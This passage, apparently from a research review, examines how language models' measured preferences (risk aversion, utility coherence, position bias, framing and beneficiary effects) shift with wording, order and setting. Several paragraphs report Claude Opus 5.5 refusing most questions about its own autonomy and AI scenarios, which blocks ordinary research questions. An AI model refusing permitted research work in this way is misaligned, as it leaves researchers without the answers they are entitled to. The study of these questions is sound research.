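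Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that the position habit also decides some choices between different portfolios, which contradicts their claim that it is harmless because it decides the answer only when the portfolios are the same. The seven open-weight models chose the same position in both orders in 14% of real trade-offs between return and risk, and in 42% of the pairs that were about equally good by the model's own estimated utility. These are the choices for which someone would most want to know the model's preference.

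### How risk-averse the models are

To estimate risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means risk aversion. All twelve estimates were positive, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3.

The differences are large enough to change which investment a model should choose. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. With Qwen's β, their utilities are 4.6 and 8.8, so Qwen should choose the riskier one. With Ministral's β, the utilities are 3.6 and 0.1, so Ministral should choose the safer one.

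Ministral's risk aversion depends on the prompt's wording, though. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in two other wordings, its β fell to 0.0043 both times, and at that value it too should take the riskier portfolio. The estimate for Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 in one of these wordings. All the open-weight models remained risk-averse in every wording, so the sign of β is much better established than the models' ranking. The estimator seems sound, since it recovered the right values when Buchanan and Foster trained models to have a chosen β.

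### Is a utility too easy to fit?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that one can always fit a utility to a fixed set of choices, an argument for which they cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs. In the three-option cycle, for example, the program found a ranking even though no ranking was consistent with the choices.

Testing the utilities on held-out pairs partly answers this objection, because utilities fitted to random answers would predict those choices no better than chance. But a model that followed any orderly rule would also pass this test. If a model always chose the option with the longer description, its choices would never form a cycle, and its utilities would predict the held-out pairs perfectly while measuring only length. To rule this out, researchers have to change what an outcome offers and see whether the model's choices change accordingly.

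Ajayi and colleagues did this. If a model prefers a generator to some other outcome, it should also prefer an improved generator to that outcome. If it doesn't, its preferences are circular, because it prefers the generator to the other outcome, the improved generator to the original, and the other outcome to the improved generator.

The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven. GPT-5.5 then checked that the versions were in the right order and differed in only one property, which left 100 ladders. The check for a single differing property was lenient. Of 146 ladders, 9 passed outright and 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers let the inconclusive ones through, so some steps may change more than one property.

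The model chose between each version and each of the same 30 comparison statements, ten times in each order. For each ladder and statement, the results form a curve of seven percentages, which show how often the model chose each version. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall as the versions improve.

A curve fails if it has even one small dip. A curve of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth value were 48%. Chance alone can produce such a dip. Suppose a model's true probability of choosing the ladder's version rises from 50% to 60% at some step. With 20 independent answers at each level, the better version would still be chosen less often than the one before it about one time in five, and each curve has six steps at which a dip could occur. Ajayi and colleagues used a temperature of zero, at which repeated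 answers vary little, so quirks in the wording of the versions probably cause more of the dips than chance does.

### What reasoning changes

Six models took the test both with and without reasoning before answering. The table gives their strict scores and the share of curves in which a statistical test detected a rise.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Detectable rise, no reasoning | Detectable rise, reasoning |
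|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the strict score of every model except GLM-4.5 Hybrid, most of all in the GPT-5.4 family. But it lowered the share of curves with a detectable rise in all six models. A likely reason is that a flat curve passes the strict test because it never falls. If a model always chooses the comparison statement over all seven versions, its curve passes even though its choices show no response to the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6, which has the highest strict score, also has notably flat curves.

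A flat curve isn't necessarily a fault, since a model should prefer even a poor generator to an asteroid impact. But reasoning may have raised the strict scores partly by making the choices more one-sided. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which could have given it an advantage.

The models do much better on the softer measures. When Ajayi and colleagues asked directly which of two versions was better, the models agreed with the ladder 97% of the time on average. The best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls explained on average 93% of the variation in the seven percentages. The researchers also fitted a formula to 80% of the data and used it to predict the model's choices in the rest from the version's place on the ladder and the comparison statement. Given one case where the model had chosen the ladder's version and one where it hadn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability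 92% of the time. This fell to 66% when the researchers shuffled the places on the ladder.

The measures differed widely for GLM-4.5 Base, a model without post-training. Only 10.1% of its curves never fell, but 87.4% had a detectable rise. The researchers read this model's probabilities directly instead of counting answers, so even a tiny dip would have counted as a fall.

Most of the models therefore respond to improvements in the right direction, but unreliably from one step to the next. Ajayi and colleagues think this is too little to count as coherent values. They argue that random imprecision would affect all topics equally, whereas the models did worst on "religion" and "personal freedom" and best on "life and species". However, religion has only one ladder, personal freedom three, and life and species four, so a few badly built ladders could produce the same pattern.

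Strict monotonicity did not rise with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 (8B) without reasoning scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent. Their results count against a general rule that bigger models have more coherent values, but they don't refute Mazeika and colleagues' original finding. That study measured how well a utility predicts choices among very different outcomes, and a model can get better at ranking those without getting better at telling a good generator from a slightly better one.

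## Changes of wording, order and answer format

Ajayi and colleagues improved the options and checked whether the models' choices changed accordingly. The opposite test is to change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the choices stay the same. Researchers have done this with gambles, hotel rooms, baby names, cover letters and opinion surveys.

### Which changes a preference should ignore

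Swapping two options, or their labels, is the cleanest test because it doesn't change the options themselves. A paraphrase is a fair test only if it asks the same question. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had a language model write 50 versions of "Which of these two names do you prefer?" One version, "Regarding these two names, which one would you put first?", can reasonably be read as asking about order instead of preference, and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always answered it with the name that comes first in the alphabet.

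A researcher can ask for a single letter, free text, or JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. The format is unrelated to the options, but free text also lets the model write out its reasoning or refuse. Similarly, showing a series of offers together also reveals the whole range of amounts to the model.

Letting a model reason before it answers is the most debatable change. If a model miscalculates an average payoff when it answers immediately but gets it right when it writes out the sum, its first answer came from a mistaken belief, and the second is better evidence of what it prefers. This explanation is harder to apply to a choice between two names, where there is nothing to calculate.

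### Separating position from preference

Suppose a model leans towards the kayak over the horse by d, measured in log odds, and whichever option comes first gets an extra push b. The probability that the model picks the kayak is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b))) when the kayak comes first, and

1 / (1 + exp(−(d − b))) when it comes second.

If d is 1 and b is 3, the model picks the kayak 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. Counterbalancing, or averaging over both orders, gives 55%, but without the position habit the model would have picked the kayak 73% of the time. Averaging the choices therefore preserves the direction of the preference but understates its strength, and the larger b is, the closer the average gets to 50%.

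Averaging the log odds instead, as Buchanan and Foster did with the models' scores, recovers d exactly. A researcher who sees only the choices can fit an intercept, a constant that captures the pull of the first position. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, did so with hotel bookings, using the formula

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + f(p_A) − f(p_B) + γ·(x_A − x_B)))).

Here p is the price, f describes how the model responds to it, x is the other attributes, such as stars and review scores, and γ contains their weights. Swapping the hotels reverses the sign of every term except c, so the effect of position can be estimated separately from the effects of the hotels' attributes. The method assumes that position has an equally strong effect in every question.

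Kireyev gave 28 models 3,600 hotel-booking tasks, each in two orders, and five small models took the earlier hotel in 88% to 100% of cases. Such answers carry little or no information about how the models weigh price and other attributes. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 lowered the share for one of the five, Qwen3 0.6B, from 98.5% to 52.2%. Its choices had become nearly random, and the hotels' attributes still explained almost none of them.

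Larger models also favor the first option. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose a room from each of 240 pairs in a Hong Kong hotel, then repeated the questions with the rooms swapped. Llama 3.3 70B's constant for Option B was −1.98 before the swap and −1.93 after it, which means the model favored Option A both times. The sign would have flipped if the model had favored Option A only because the better rooms were listed first.

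Dividing the constant by the model's weight on price converts it into money, which shows how much position matters relative to price. For Llama, being listed first had the same effect as a price cut of about HK$960 in one run and HK$660 in the other, for rooms costing HK$1,600 to HK$3,200. Gemini 3.1 Pro had larger constants, −2.42 and −2.89, but it responded far more strongly to price, so being listed first was equivalent to a price cut of only about HK$100 to HK$150.

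The habit also varies by task within the same model. Llama 3.1 (8B) was among the least influenced by position of Buchanan and Foster's twelve models when the two portfolios were identical, yet it was one of Kireyev's five locked models. Blumer and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first option 82% of the time with baby names and 63% with numbers. GPT-5 Mini had almost no position habit with names but favoured the second option with invented cities. Researchers therefore have to measure the habit again for each new task.

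The order of the options can also determine whether a model answers at all. In a scenario about the model's own autonomy, Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Counterbalancing can't correct this bias, because nearly all the remaining answers come from the trials with the sure option first.

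### The token game reworded

The token game from the opening example puts all these changes on one scale, because every version of the prompt yields a certainty equivalent in tokens. To estimate it from the eleven offers of 5 to 15 sure tokens, Mikaelson and colleagues fitted a curve for the chance of taking s sure tokens:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁s))).

The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%, which is −β₀/β₁.

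The researchers changed the prompt in six ways. Four of them vary the answer format (multiple choice, JSON or free text), the order of the two options, whether the eleven offers appear together or separately, and whether the model explains its thinking first. The fifth rewords one element of the prompt at a time. Some versions state the odds as decimals or put the options in a table, and others rewrite the instructions in the tone of a legal contract, a sports commentary or a detective novel. The paper reports 37 rewordings, but its appendix lists 31, including the original. Two of the rewordings add that the model's goal is to maximise its tokens, which is arguably new information.

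The sixth change adds a sentence to the question, which gives 31 versions, again including the original. Some of the added sentences are distractions, such as a fact about the widening of the Atlantic. Others push toward one option, such as "Most people choose the certain amount in questions like this", and each of these has a counterpart that pushes the other way.

The gamble in this game is worth 10 tokens on average, so a risk-neutral model takes it over 9 sure tokens or fewer and takes 11 or more sure tokens over the gamble. Its score depends on what it does at 10, where the two options are equal. If it always takes the sure tokens, the fitted curve crosses 50% halfway between 9 and 10, for a score of about 9.5. If it always gambles, the score is 10.5. A slightly risk-averse model can also score 9.5, because any r between 0 and about 0.13 in the usual utility formula produces the same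 eleven choices.

Fifteen OpenAI models from five generations played the game with the changes of format, order, layout and reasoning, but without the rewordings and added sentences. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 (an r of about 0.29) to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models' averages changed less steadily, with GPT-4.1 mini at 10.02 and GPT-5.4 nano at 7.06, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality. Over the same generations, the answers came to depend less on how the question was asked, perhaps because newer models calculate the average payoff, though there were a few exceptions among the smaller models.

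Four current models were also given the rewordings and added sentences. They used their default reasoning settings, so the reasoning change doesn't apply to them. The table shows how many tokens each change moved the certainty equivalent by. For rewordings and added sentences, it gives the largest difference among the 80% of versions that agreed most closely.

| Change | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
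|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (spread over repetitions) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Rewording | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Larger numbers mean less stability, so Opus 5 is the least stable of the four on every measure. Its shifts are too large to be chance. Mikaelson and colleagues obtained the 0.312 by multiplying the standard error of the certainty equivalent by the square root of the number of repetitions. With 50 repetitions, the standard error is about 0.04, so chance would spread the middle 80% of the rewordings over roughly 0.11 tokens. The actual spread was 0.86 tokens. Swapping the two options moved Opus 5 further than most of the rewordings did.

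The other three models may have shifted even though their measured shift is zero, because the game can miss shifts of nearly a token. A model that always chooses the option it values more gives the same eleven answers whether its certainty equivalent is 9.1 or 9.9 tokens. Smaller steps around 10 tokens would show whether these three models shifted.

### Choices that arithmetic can't settle

There is no way to calculate which of two baby names is better. Blumer and colleagues gave five models 200 pairs each of names, numbers and invented cities, with all 50 wordings and both orders. The models shared some clear leanings. They chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time, and they favoured baby names popular in 2020 over those popular in 1960.

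The wording changed the strength of many of these leanings, and sometimes their direction. Its influence varied widely between models. It accounted for 19.5% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's choices between numbers and 3.6% in Gemini 3 Flash's, though the effect in Gemini could have been due to chance. Most of the remaining variance was random variation from one answer to the next, as expected at a temperature of 1.

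In an earlier set of comparisons, Blumer and colleagues also looked for the ranking that contradicted the fewest choices. A third of the choices contradicted even the best ranking when they asked "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?", but only 0.2% did when they asked which number the model would put first. The question that produced the most consistent answers was barely about preference, because sorting numbers follows a fixed rule.

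Pooling the wordings also made the answers fit a single ranking better. With names, 10% to 28% of choices contradicted the best-fitting ranking for nearly every individual wording, compared with 7% when each pair was decided by a vote across all 50 wordings. This is some evidence that the wordings measure a shared preference, each with its own error.

Choices between tasks are also partly stable when the answer format changes. In an experiment from March 2026, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve activities, including writing a poem, designing a water filter, planning a pandemic and doing nothing. Doing nothing was fixed at a rating of zero. Each other task's rating had the same sign in free text and in JSON, but some ratings changed in size by more than sampling error could explain. The JSON version also forced a choice, while the free-text version let the models reason and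 refuse, so any of these differences could have caused the changes.

Survey answers were less stable still, at least in models from 2024. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 opinion questions with four possible answers each. They reversed the order of the answers, and separately varied whether models had to reply with a number or the full text of the answer. The resulting shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between 15 countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's average moves that far if its answers shift one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions. That is not a large shift, but national averages are so close together that a model whose answers move that much can't reliably be counted as closer to one country than to another.

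Khan and colleagues also had the models compare cover letters written in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Rating two letters together instead of separately made a significant difference for three of the six contrasts, and so did asking for reasons first. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales had smaller effects, but they were significant for five of the six contrasts.

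When asked whose lives to save on an answer scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. It chose "No preference" for every pair of countries once a midpoint was added. Both results could come from a very slight preference that shows only when the model has to choose one country.

### Direction or only strength?

Kireyev retested six of the hotel-booking models with the details in JSON and with the price moved to the top, and retested five of them with reasoning before the answer. Every model still preferred better reviews and lower prices, except that Phi-4 Mini stopped responding to price in the JSON version. Kireyev concludes that the format changes how sharply a model chooses and how many dollars it will pay for quality, but not the direction of its preferences.

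That is an easy test to pass, because almost anyone sensible prefers cheaper rooms and better reviews. A traveller would care more about which room the model books when the better one costs more, which depends on the relative size of the two weights. With the weights fitted to its original answers, Phi-4 Mini would choose a $500 room over a $250 room whose review score is one point lower about 94% of the time, other things being equal. With the weights fitted to its answers after reasoning, it would do so about 46% of the time. The model went from strongly favouring the expensive room to slightly favouring the cheap one, even though neither weight changed sign.

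A change in the strength of a preference can therefore reverse a choice in a real trade-off if the model is close enough to indifferent between the options. When the choice is one-sided, such as between a water filter and a pandemic, the model will probably pick the same option under any reasonable wording.

Reusens and colleagues found the same sensitivity in what models would pay for features of a hotel room. Across three paraphrases in both orders, Gemini 3.1 Pro's values stayed fairly close together, while Llama 3.3 70B's varied so much that some turned negative, implying it would pay to avoid a feature. Removing breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the hotel club roughly halved the value of club access. Adding famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for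 the other two models. These additions describe a better view, so they change more than the wording, but a fourfold increase still seems large for two sentences of description.

Format can also change how models compare with one another. In Kireyev's tests, the ranking of the six models by what they would pay for a review point was almost the same with JSON or reordered details. When five of the models reasoned before answering, Phi-4 Mini fell from first to third among them. In the experiment by Reusens and colleagues, swapping the two rooms reversed the order of all three models. The amount Llama 3.3 70B would pay for a harbour view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from HK$264 to HK$241, while GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365. Some of the reversal may be noise, because estimates from 240 choices are imprecise and GPT-4o's response to the view wasn't statistically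 significant in the first run.

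## Changes of stakes, beneficiary and setting

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers in the token game however researchers reworded it, but it chose more cautiously when a similar gamble involved teachers' pensions. This shift could be the same kind of error as choosing a different hotel room because the list was reordered. It could also be good judgement, since a pension fund that falls short does more harm than a lost round of a game. The size of the shift doesn't show which explanation is right.

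It helps to ask what the change of setting alters. A chooser can have a reason to answer differently if the change affects any of these:

- outcomes: what each option delivers, and how much that matters to whoever receives it;
- duties: whom the chooser is acting for, and what it owes them;
- information: facts about the situation, or about what someone wants.

If a change to the question leaves the stakes, beneficiary and setting the same but the answers still shift, the shift is an elicitation artifact. If the change alters one of them, a shift may be justified, provided it goes in a direction that the new fact supports. A model can also fail this test by giving the same answer when the answer should change, which would raise its consistency score.

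### Larger sums

Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities offered models gambles with an even chance of paying 0.5 or 1.5 times an average amount. They raised the average from $10 to $10 million and compared each gamble with 41 sure amounts. The prompt stated the average payoff, so the models didn't have to calculate it.

Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the average payoff for certainty when the stakes were $10, and about 24% when they were $10 million. Over the same range, the share given up rose from about 5% to about 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from nothing to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two smaller or older models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout.

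With the usual utility formula, Sonnet's r would have to rise from about 0.75 to about 1.9. But that calculation treats the prize as all the money the chooser has. Someone with $6 million in savings who applied the formula to their total wealth, with r = 1, would be nearly indifferent to risk at $10 and would give up 8% to avoid it at $10 million, which matches GPT-5.6 at both stakes. So becoming more cautious as the stakes rise can be reasonable. Sonnet's behaviour at $10 is harder to defend, because a person with r = 1 would give up a dollar to avoid a gamble between $5 and $15 only if they had just $3 in savings.

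Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be imitating people, who also become more cautious with larger sums, or that post-training may reward caution when stakes are high. Either way, a fund manager who tests a model on a small account won't learn how it would handle the whole portfolio.

### Whose tokens, and what they buy

In another experiment, the models played for 20 tokens or nothing on behalf of themselves, another AI or a person. When choosing for someone else, they had to estimate the recipient's preferences. The researchers then gave the tokens consequences. For an AI, more tokens would mean more GPU cores or stronger steering of its later responses towards helpful behaviour, and for a person, each token was worth $10.

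The table gives the certainty equivalents without consequences, followed by two of the shifts that consequences caused. Negative shifts are towards the sure tokens.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI | Own tokens affect steering | Person's tokens worth money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 | −1.06 | not reliable |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 | not reliable | −0.25 |
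| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | none | none |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 | no valid estimate | −0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 | −0.32 | not reliable |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 | none | −0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 | −0.73 | +0.39 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 | not reliable | not reliable |

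Kimi K3 switched to the sure tokens 1.82 tokens earlier when choosing for a person than for itself, by the paper's separate estimate of the difference. Since the prompt was about the person's preferences, the shift reflects Kimi's estimate of what people prefer, which seems about right. Kimi's certainty equivalent of 7.76 for the person implies an r of about 0.27, and Opus 5's 7.98 implies about 0.25. Both fall within the range implied by five safe choices on Holt and Laury's list, which is close to the human average for small sums. GPT-5.6 was more consistent, but its choices for the person were almost risk-neutral, which is probably a worse guess about people's preferences.

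Attaching a consequence reliably shifted the models' choices in 20 of 42 usable comparisons, and 18 of those shifts were towards the sure amount. Opus 5 shifted about twice as far when its own tokens affected steering as when they bought GPU cores. These shifts may be justified, but the prompts gave no exchange rate for cores or steering. If each additional unit of steering is worth less than the last, a model should prefer the sure tokens even if it doesn't dislike risk.

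The paper also concludes that beneficiary and consequence have separate, additive effects, but its design cannot show this. Gemini moved 0.39 tokens when a person replaced it as the beneficiary and another 0.67 when the person's tokens became worth money, for a total of 1.06. Two successive steps always add up to the total distance, whether or not the effects interact. To test for an interaction, the researchers would also have had to attach money to the model's own tokens.

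### Pensions and the model's own autonomy

Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote thirteen realistic scenarios, each with a sure option and an even gamble. Six concern decisions for people, such as choosing a crop during a drought or a method of building a subway. The other seven concern the AI itself, including its computing power and number of users. Most models were close to risk-neutral in most scenarios. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six scenarios, giving up more than 20% of the average payoff, while GPT-5.6 and Gemini were strongly risk-averse only in the pension scenario.

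In the paper, a fund manager chooses between a fund with a fixed annual return and one that will return either 12% or 2% a year for a decade. The paper treats 7%, the average of the two rates, as the neutral point. But after ten years, each dollar will have grown to $3.11 or $1.22, for an average of $2.16, and a fixed fund would need to return 8.0% a year to match that. A manager with r = 1 would accept a fixed 6.9%. The neutral point therefore depends on whether one averages the rates or the final amounts. Several models chose a fixed 5.5%, which is cautious by any of these standards. They cited the harm a shortfall would do to retired teachers, which a fund manager has a duty to consider.

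Opus 5 didn't always reach the same conclusion, though. In one published answer, it took a fixed 5%, arguing that an r of about 5 would justify this, which is correct if the formula is applied to the money after ten years. In another, it rejected the same 5%, claiming that the risky fund was worth a sure 5.9% a year even at an r of 10. That figure is right for a single year's return, but over ten years the equivalent is about 2.8%. If the written reasoning reflects how Opus 5 chose, which isn't certain, a mistake in applying the formula contributed to the inconsistency.

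In the autonomy scenario, the gamble allows the model to make either 80 or 10 of every 100 decisions without human review, an average of 45. Opus 5 preferred a guaranteed 14 to the gamble. It explained that it doesn't value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches errors. A certainty equivalent measures attitude to risk only if the model prefers more of the good to less, so a low one here may have little to do with risk. But if Opus 5 had simply been minimising its autonomy, it would have gambled whenever the guaranteed number was above 45, and it didn't. Gemini and GPT-5.6 calculated the average and took the gamble when the guaranteed number was 34.

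### Turning the results into profiles

The scenarios differ in their numbers as well as their stories. To separate the two, Mikaelson and colleagues gave each model sixteen bare gambles with different averages and spreads, and fitted a formula that predicts its answer to any similar gamble. They put all answers on one scale,

u = (c − L) / (H − L),

where c is the certainty equivalent and L and H are the gamble's low and high payoffs. Risk neutrality is 0.5. The effect of a story is the model's actual u minus the u predicted from the numbers.

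By this measure, no story had a significant effect on Sonnet 5, and only the pension scenario had one on GPT-5.6, Gemini and DeepSeek. Of the nine scenarios that made Opus 5 more cautious, the one about autonomy had the largest effect, lowering its u by 0.44. Llama 4, by contrast, was more cautious with bare gambles than with any story, apparently because it defaulted to a cautious decision maker when the prompt didn't describe one.

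The researchers then summarised each model's behaviour in these scenarios and the token game in a profile with three parts: its average attitude to risk, whether it flips between risk-averse and risk-seeking in different settings, and whether it switches to the sure amount gradually or abruptly as that amount rises. All the models except Qwen were risk-averse on average, and none flipped. Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek switched gradually in several settings, while the others mostly switched within one step. Claude Opus 5.5 has no profile because it refused too often, including in 70% of the calls about AI scenarios.

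The profiles can make a model look steadier than it is. Opus 5 scores zero for flipping even though nine scenarios shifted its choices, because the shifts were all in the same direction. In the token game, its choices shift by about 1.1 tokens when the beneficiary changes between itself and a person, but this is only 0.055 on the common scale, and the profile analysis reports no effect of context. Someone choosing a model for a particular job would need to check the results for that setting.

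Newer models are generally less sensitive to the scenario. In a comparison of seven model families, the scenario changed 65 of 131 usable results for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer ones. The older models could usually calculate the average payoff correctly, but they more often chose against it because of the scenario. Among GPT-4o's answers that followed the higher average, 35% ignored the scenario altogether, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6. This makes GPT-5.6 easier to predict, but it is a weakness when the scenario includes a duty that should affect the choice.

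### The same facts in other words

Some changes of context don't change the facts. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and one programme is certain to save 200 of them. People are more willing to gamble on an alternative when the same programme is described as one in which 400 people will die. A very literal reader might take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, but otherwise the outcomes, duties and information are identical. *CogBias* (2026), in its review of the research, describes the effect in people as robust and moderate in size.

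Gain-loss framing can have a very large effect on language models. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) found that models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the options were described in terms of losses rather than gains. The gap shrank in every model after the model read two cards with more information. However, most of the cards contained points against the risky option, and adding them changed the format of the prompt. Among 198 students, the gap was 19 points in decisions made after reading at most one card. This comparison is rough because the students always saw the gain scenarios first and chose how many cards to open.

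Wording also affects advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models high-stakes questions with the same odds expressed as gains or as losses. The type of recommendation changed in 32.4% of the sets of matching questions, more than ordinary variation between repeated answers would explain. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and direct reversals were less common. Putting the probabilities into one standard form greatly reduced the effect, so much of it may come from how models read the odds.

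Shopping is a less clear-cut case. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had twelve models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, such as chef's knives. Before each choice, the prompt described the purchase in either hedonic terms, emphasising enjoyment, or functional terms, emphasising practicality. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a hedonic description.

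The cues differ in how much information they give about the shopper's preferences. A shopper's wish to treat herself is informative, and this cue raised premium choices by 248% compared with an ordinary purchase. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account reveals very little, since the shopper keeps the unspent balance either way. This cue had the smallest effect, at 36%, but even that seems larger than so little information justifies. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov suggest that models may be inferring the user's preferences from context, which could explain why the most advanced models they tested were the most sensitive to these cues.

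In people, hedonic cues also increase attention to quality and reduce attention to price. Only 26% of model-cue combinations showed both changes. All the models still favoured higher quality and lower prices, so their choices weren't random, but the cues didn't consistently change how they traded one off against the other. Neither larger model size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the cues' effect on choices.

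The language of the prompt may also hint at who the user is. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later, in 22 languages. Both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can refer to future events without a future tense. Earlier research had found that speakers of these languages save and plan ahead more, so the models' choices may reflect a real difference between groups of people.

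Other language effects are harder to justify. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how much money models would accept for an inconvenience. Switching from English to another language changed the answers more than any other change to the prompt, and the pattern didn't clearly match differences in the cost of living. When Song and colleagues asked models to answer as particular survey respondents, prompts in Chinese produced answers further from the respondents' real ones than prompts in English did, although most of the respondents had answered in Chinese. The models already had the respondents' personal details, so the language added little information.

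### Dividing a sum of money

A change of setting can also alter what people owe one another. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models play the dictator game in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a study published by the Federal Reserve. Player A offers player B a share of a pot of money. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a purely selfish player offers nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, and the size of the pot made almost no difference.

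To measure their dislike of inequality, the researchers used the formula

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is A's own share. α measures how much A dislikes having more than B, and β how much A dislikes having less. While A has more than half the pot, giving B another 1% of it lowers A's share by 0.01 and the penalty for inequality by 0.02α. An even split is therefore best for A if α is above 0.5, and keeping everything is best if α is below 0.5.

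After conversion from the logarithms in the paper, α is about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick and between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight other models. The tenth model, Gemma 3, always offered nothing in the basic game, so the researchers couldn't estimate its α. The paper compares these results with human averages of about 0.42 for α and 0.49 for β. Many economists use the two letters the other way round, so the human figures may need to be swapped, but both are below 0.5, so most of these models seem more averse to inequality than people. The differences among the eight are less informative, because any α above 0.5 makes an even split the best choice.

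The estimates also depend on the model's role. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% when advising player A. It offered about 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and about 44% when the prompt described the game from the outside and asked it to act as player A. An adviser has a duty to the client, which may explain the 1%. But payoffs and duties don't explain the gap between 16% and 44%, because they are the same in both versions. A wish to please the user doesn't explain it either, because the user received the money in the 16% version.

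Cook and colleagues then disguised the game, a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount of p on a position, and still receives the full market price if the buyer refuses. The trader's payoffs are the same as player A's, yet offers generally moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. The researchers see this as a sign that the preference is malleable. But few people think a trader should give money to an institutional buyer, so a chooser who shares windfalls but seeks the best price in markets could make both choices without changing its values. The models' reasoning suggests another explanation, because in the undisguised game they often cited research on how people play it, and the disguise seems to have made them less likely to recall that research.

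Personas had less effect. The researchers told the models to answer as one of 60 fictional people with different jobs, ages and levels of education. The choice of persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but at most about 6% for the other models tested. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, still offered 45% but justified it in accounting terms, so a persona can evidently change how a model explains a choice without changing the choice.

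A job-search task is a better example of an unjustified shift. The model receives a daily benefit and decides whether to accept a permanent wage or wait for another offer. The researchers inferred how much it values future income, on a scale where 1 means as much as present income. Presenting the same problem as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised this estimate by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. The job-search prompt told the model to maximise its lifetime income, so the only reason to value future income less was the stated chance of dying. The low estimates probably reflect mistakes in solving the problem more than a preference for quick rewards.

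### What counts as the same preference

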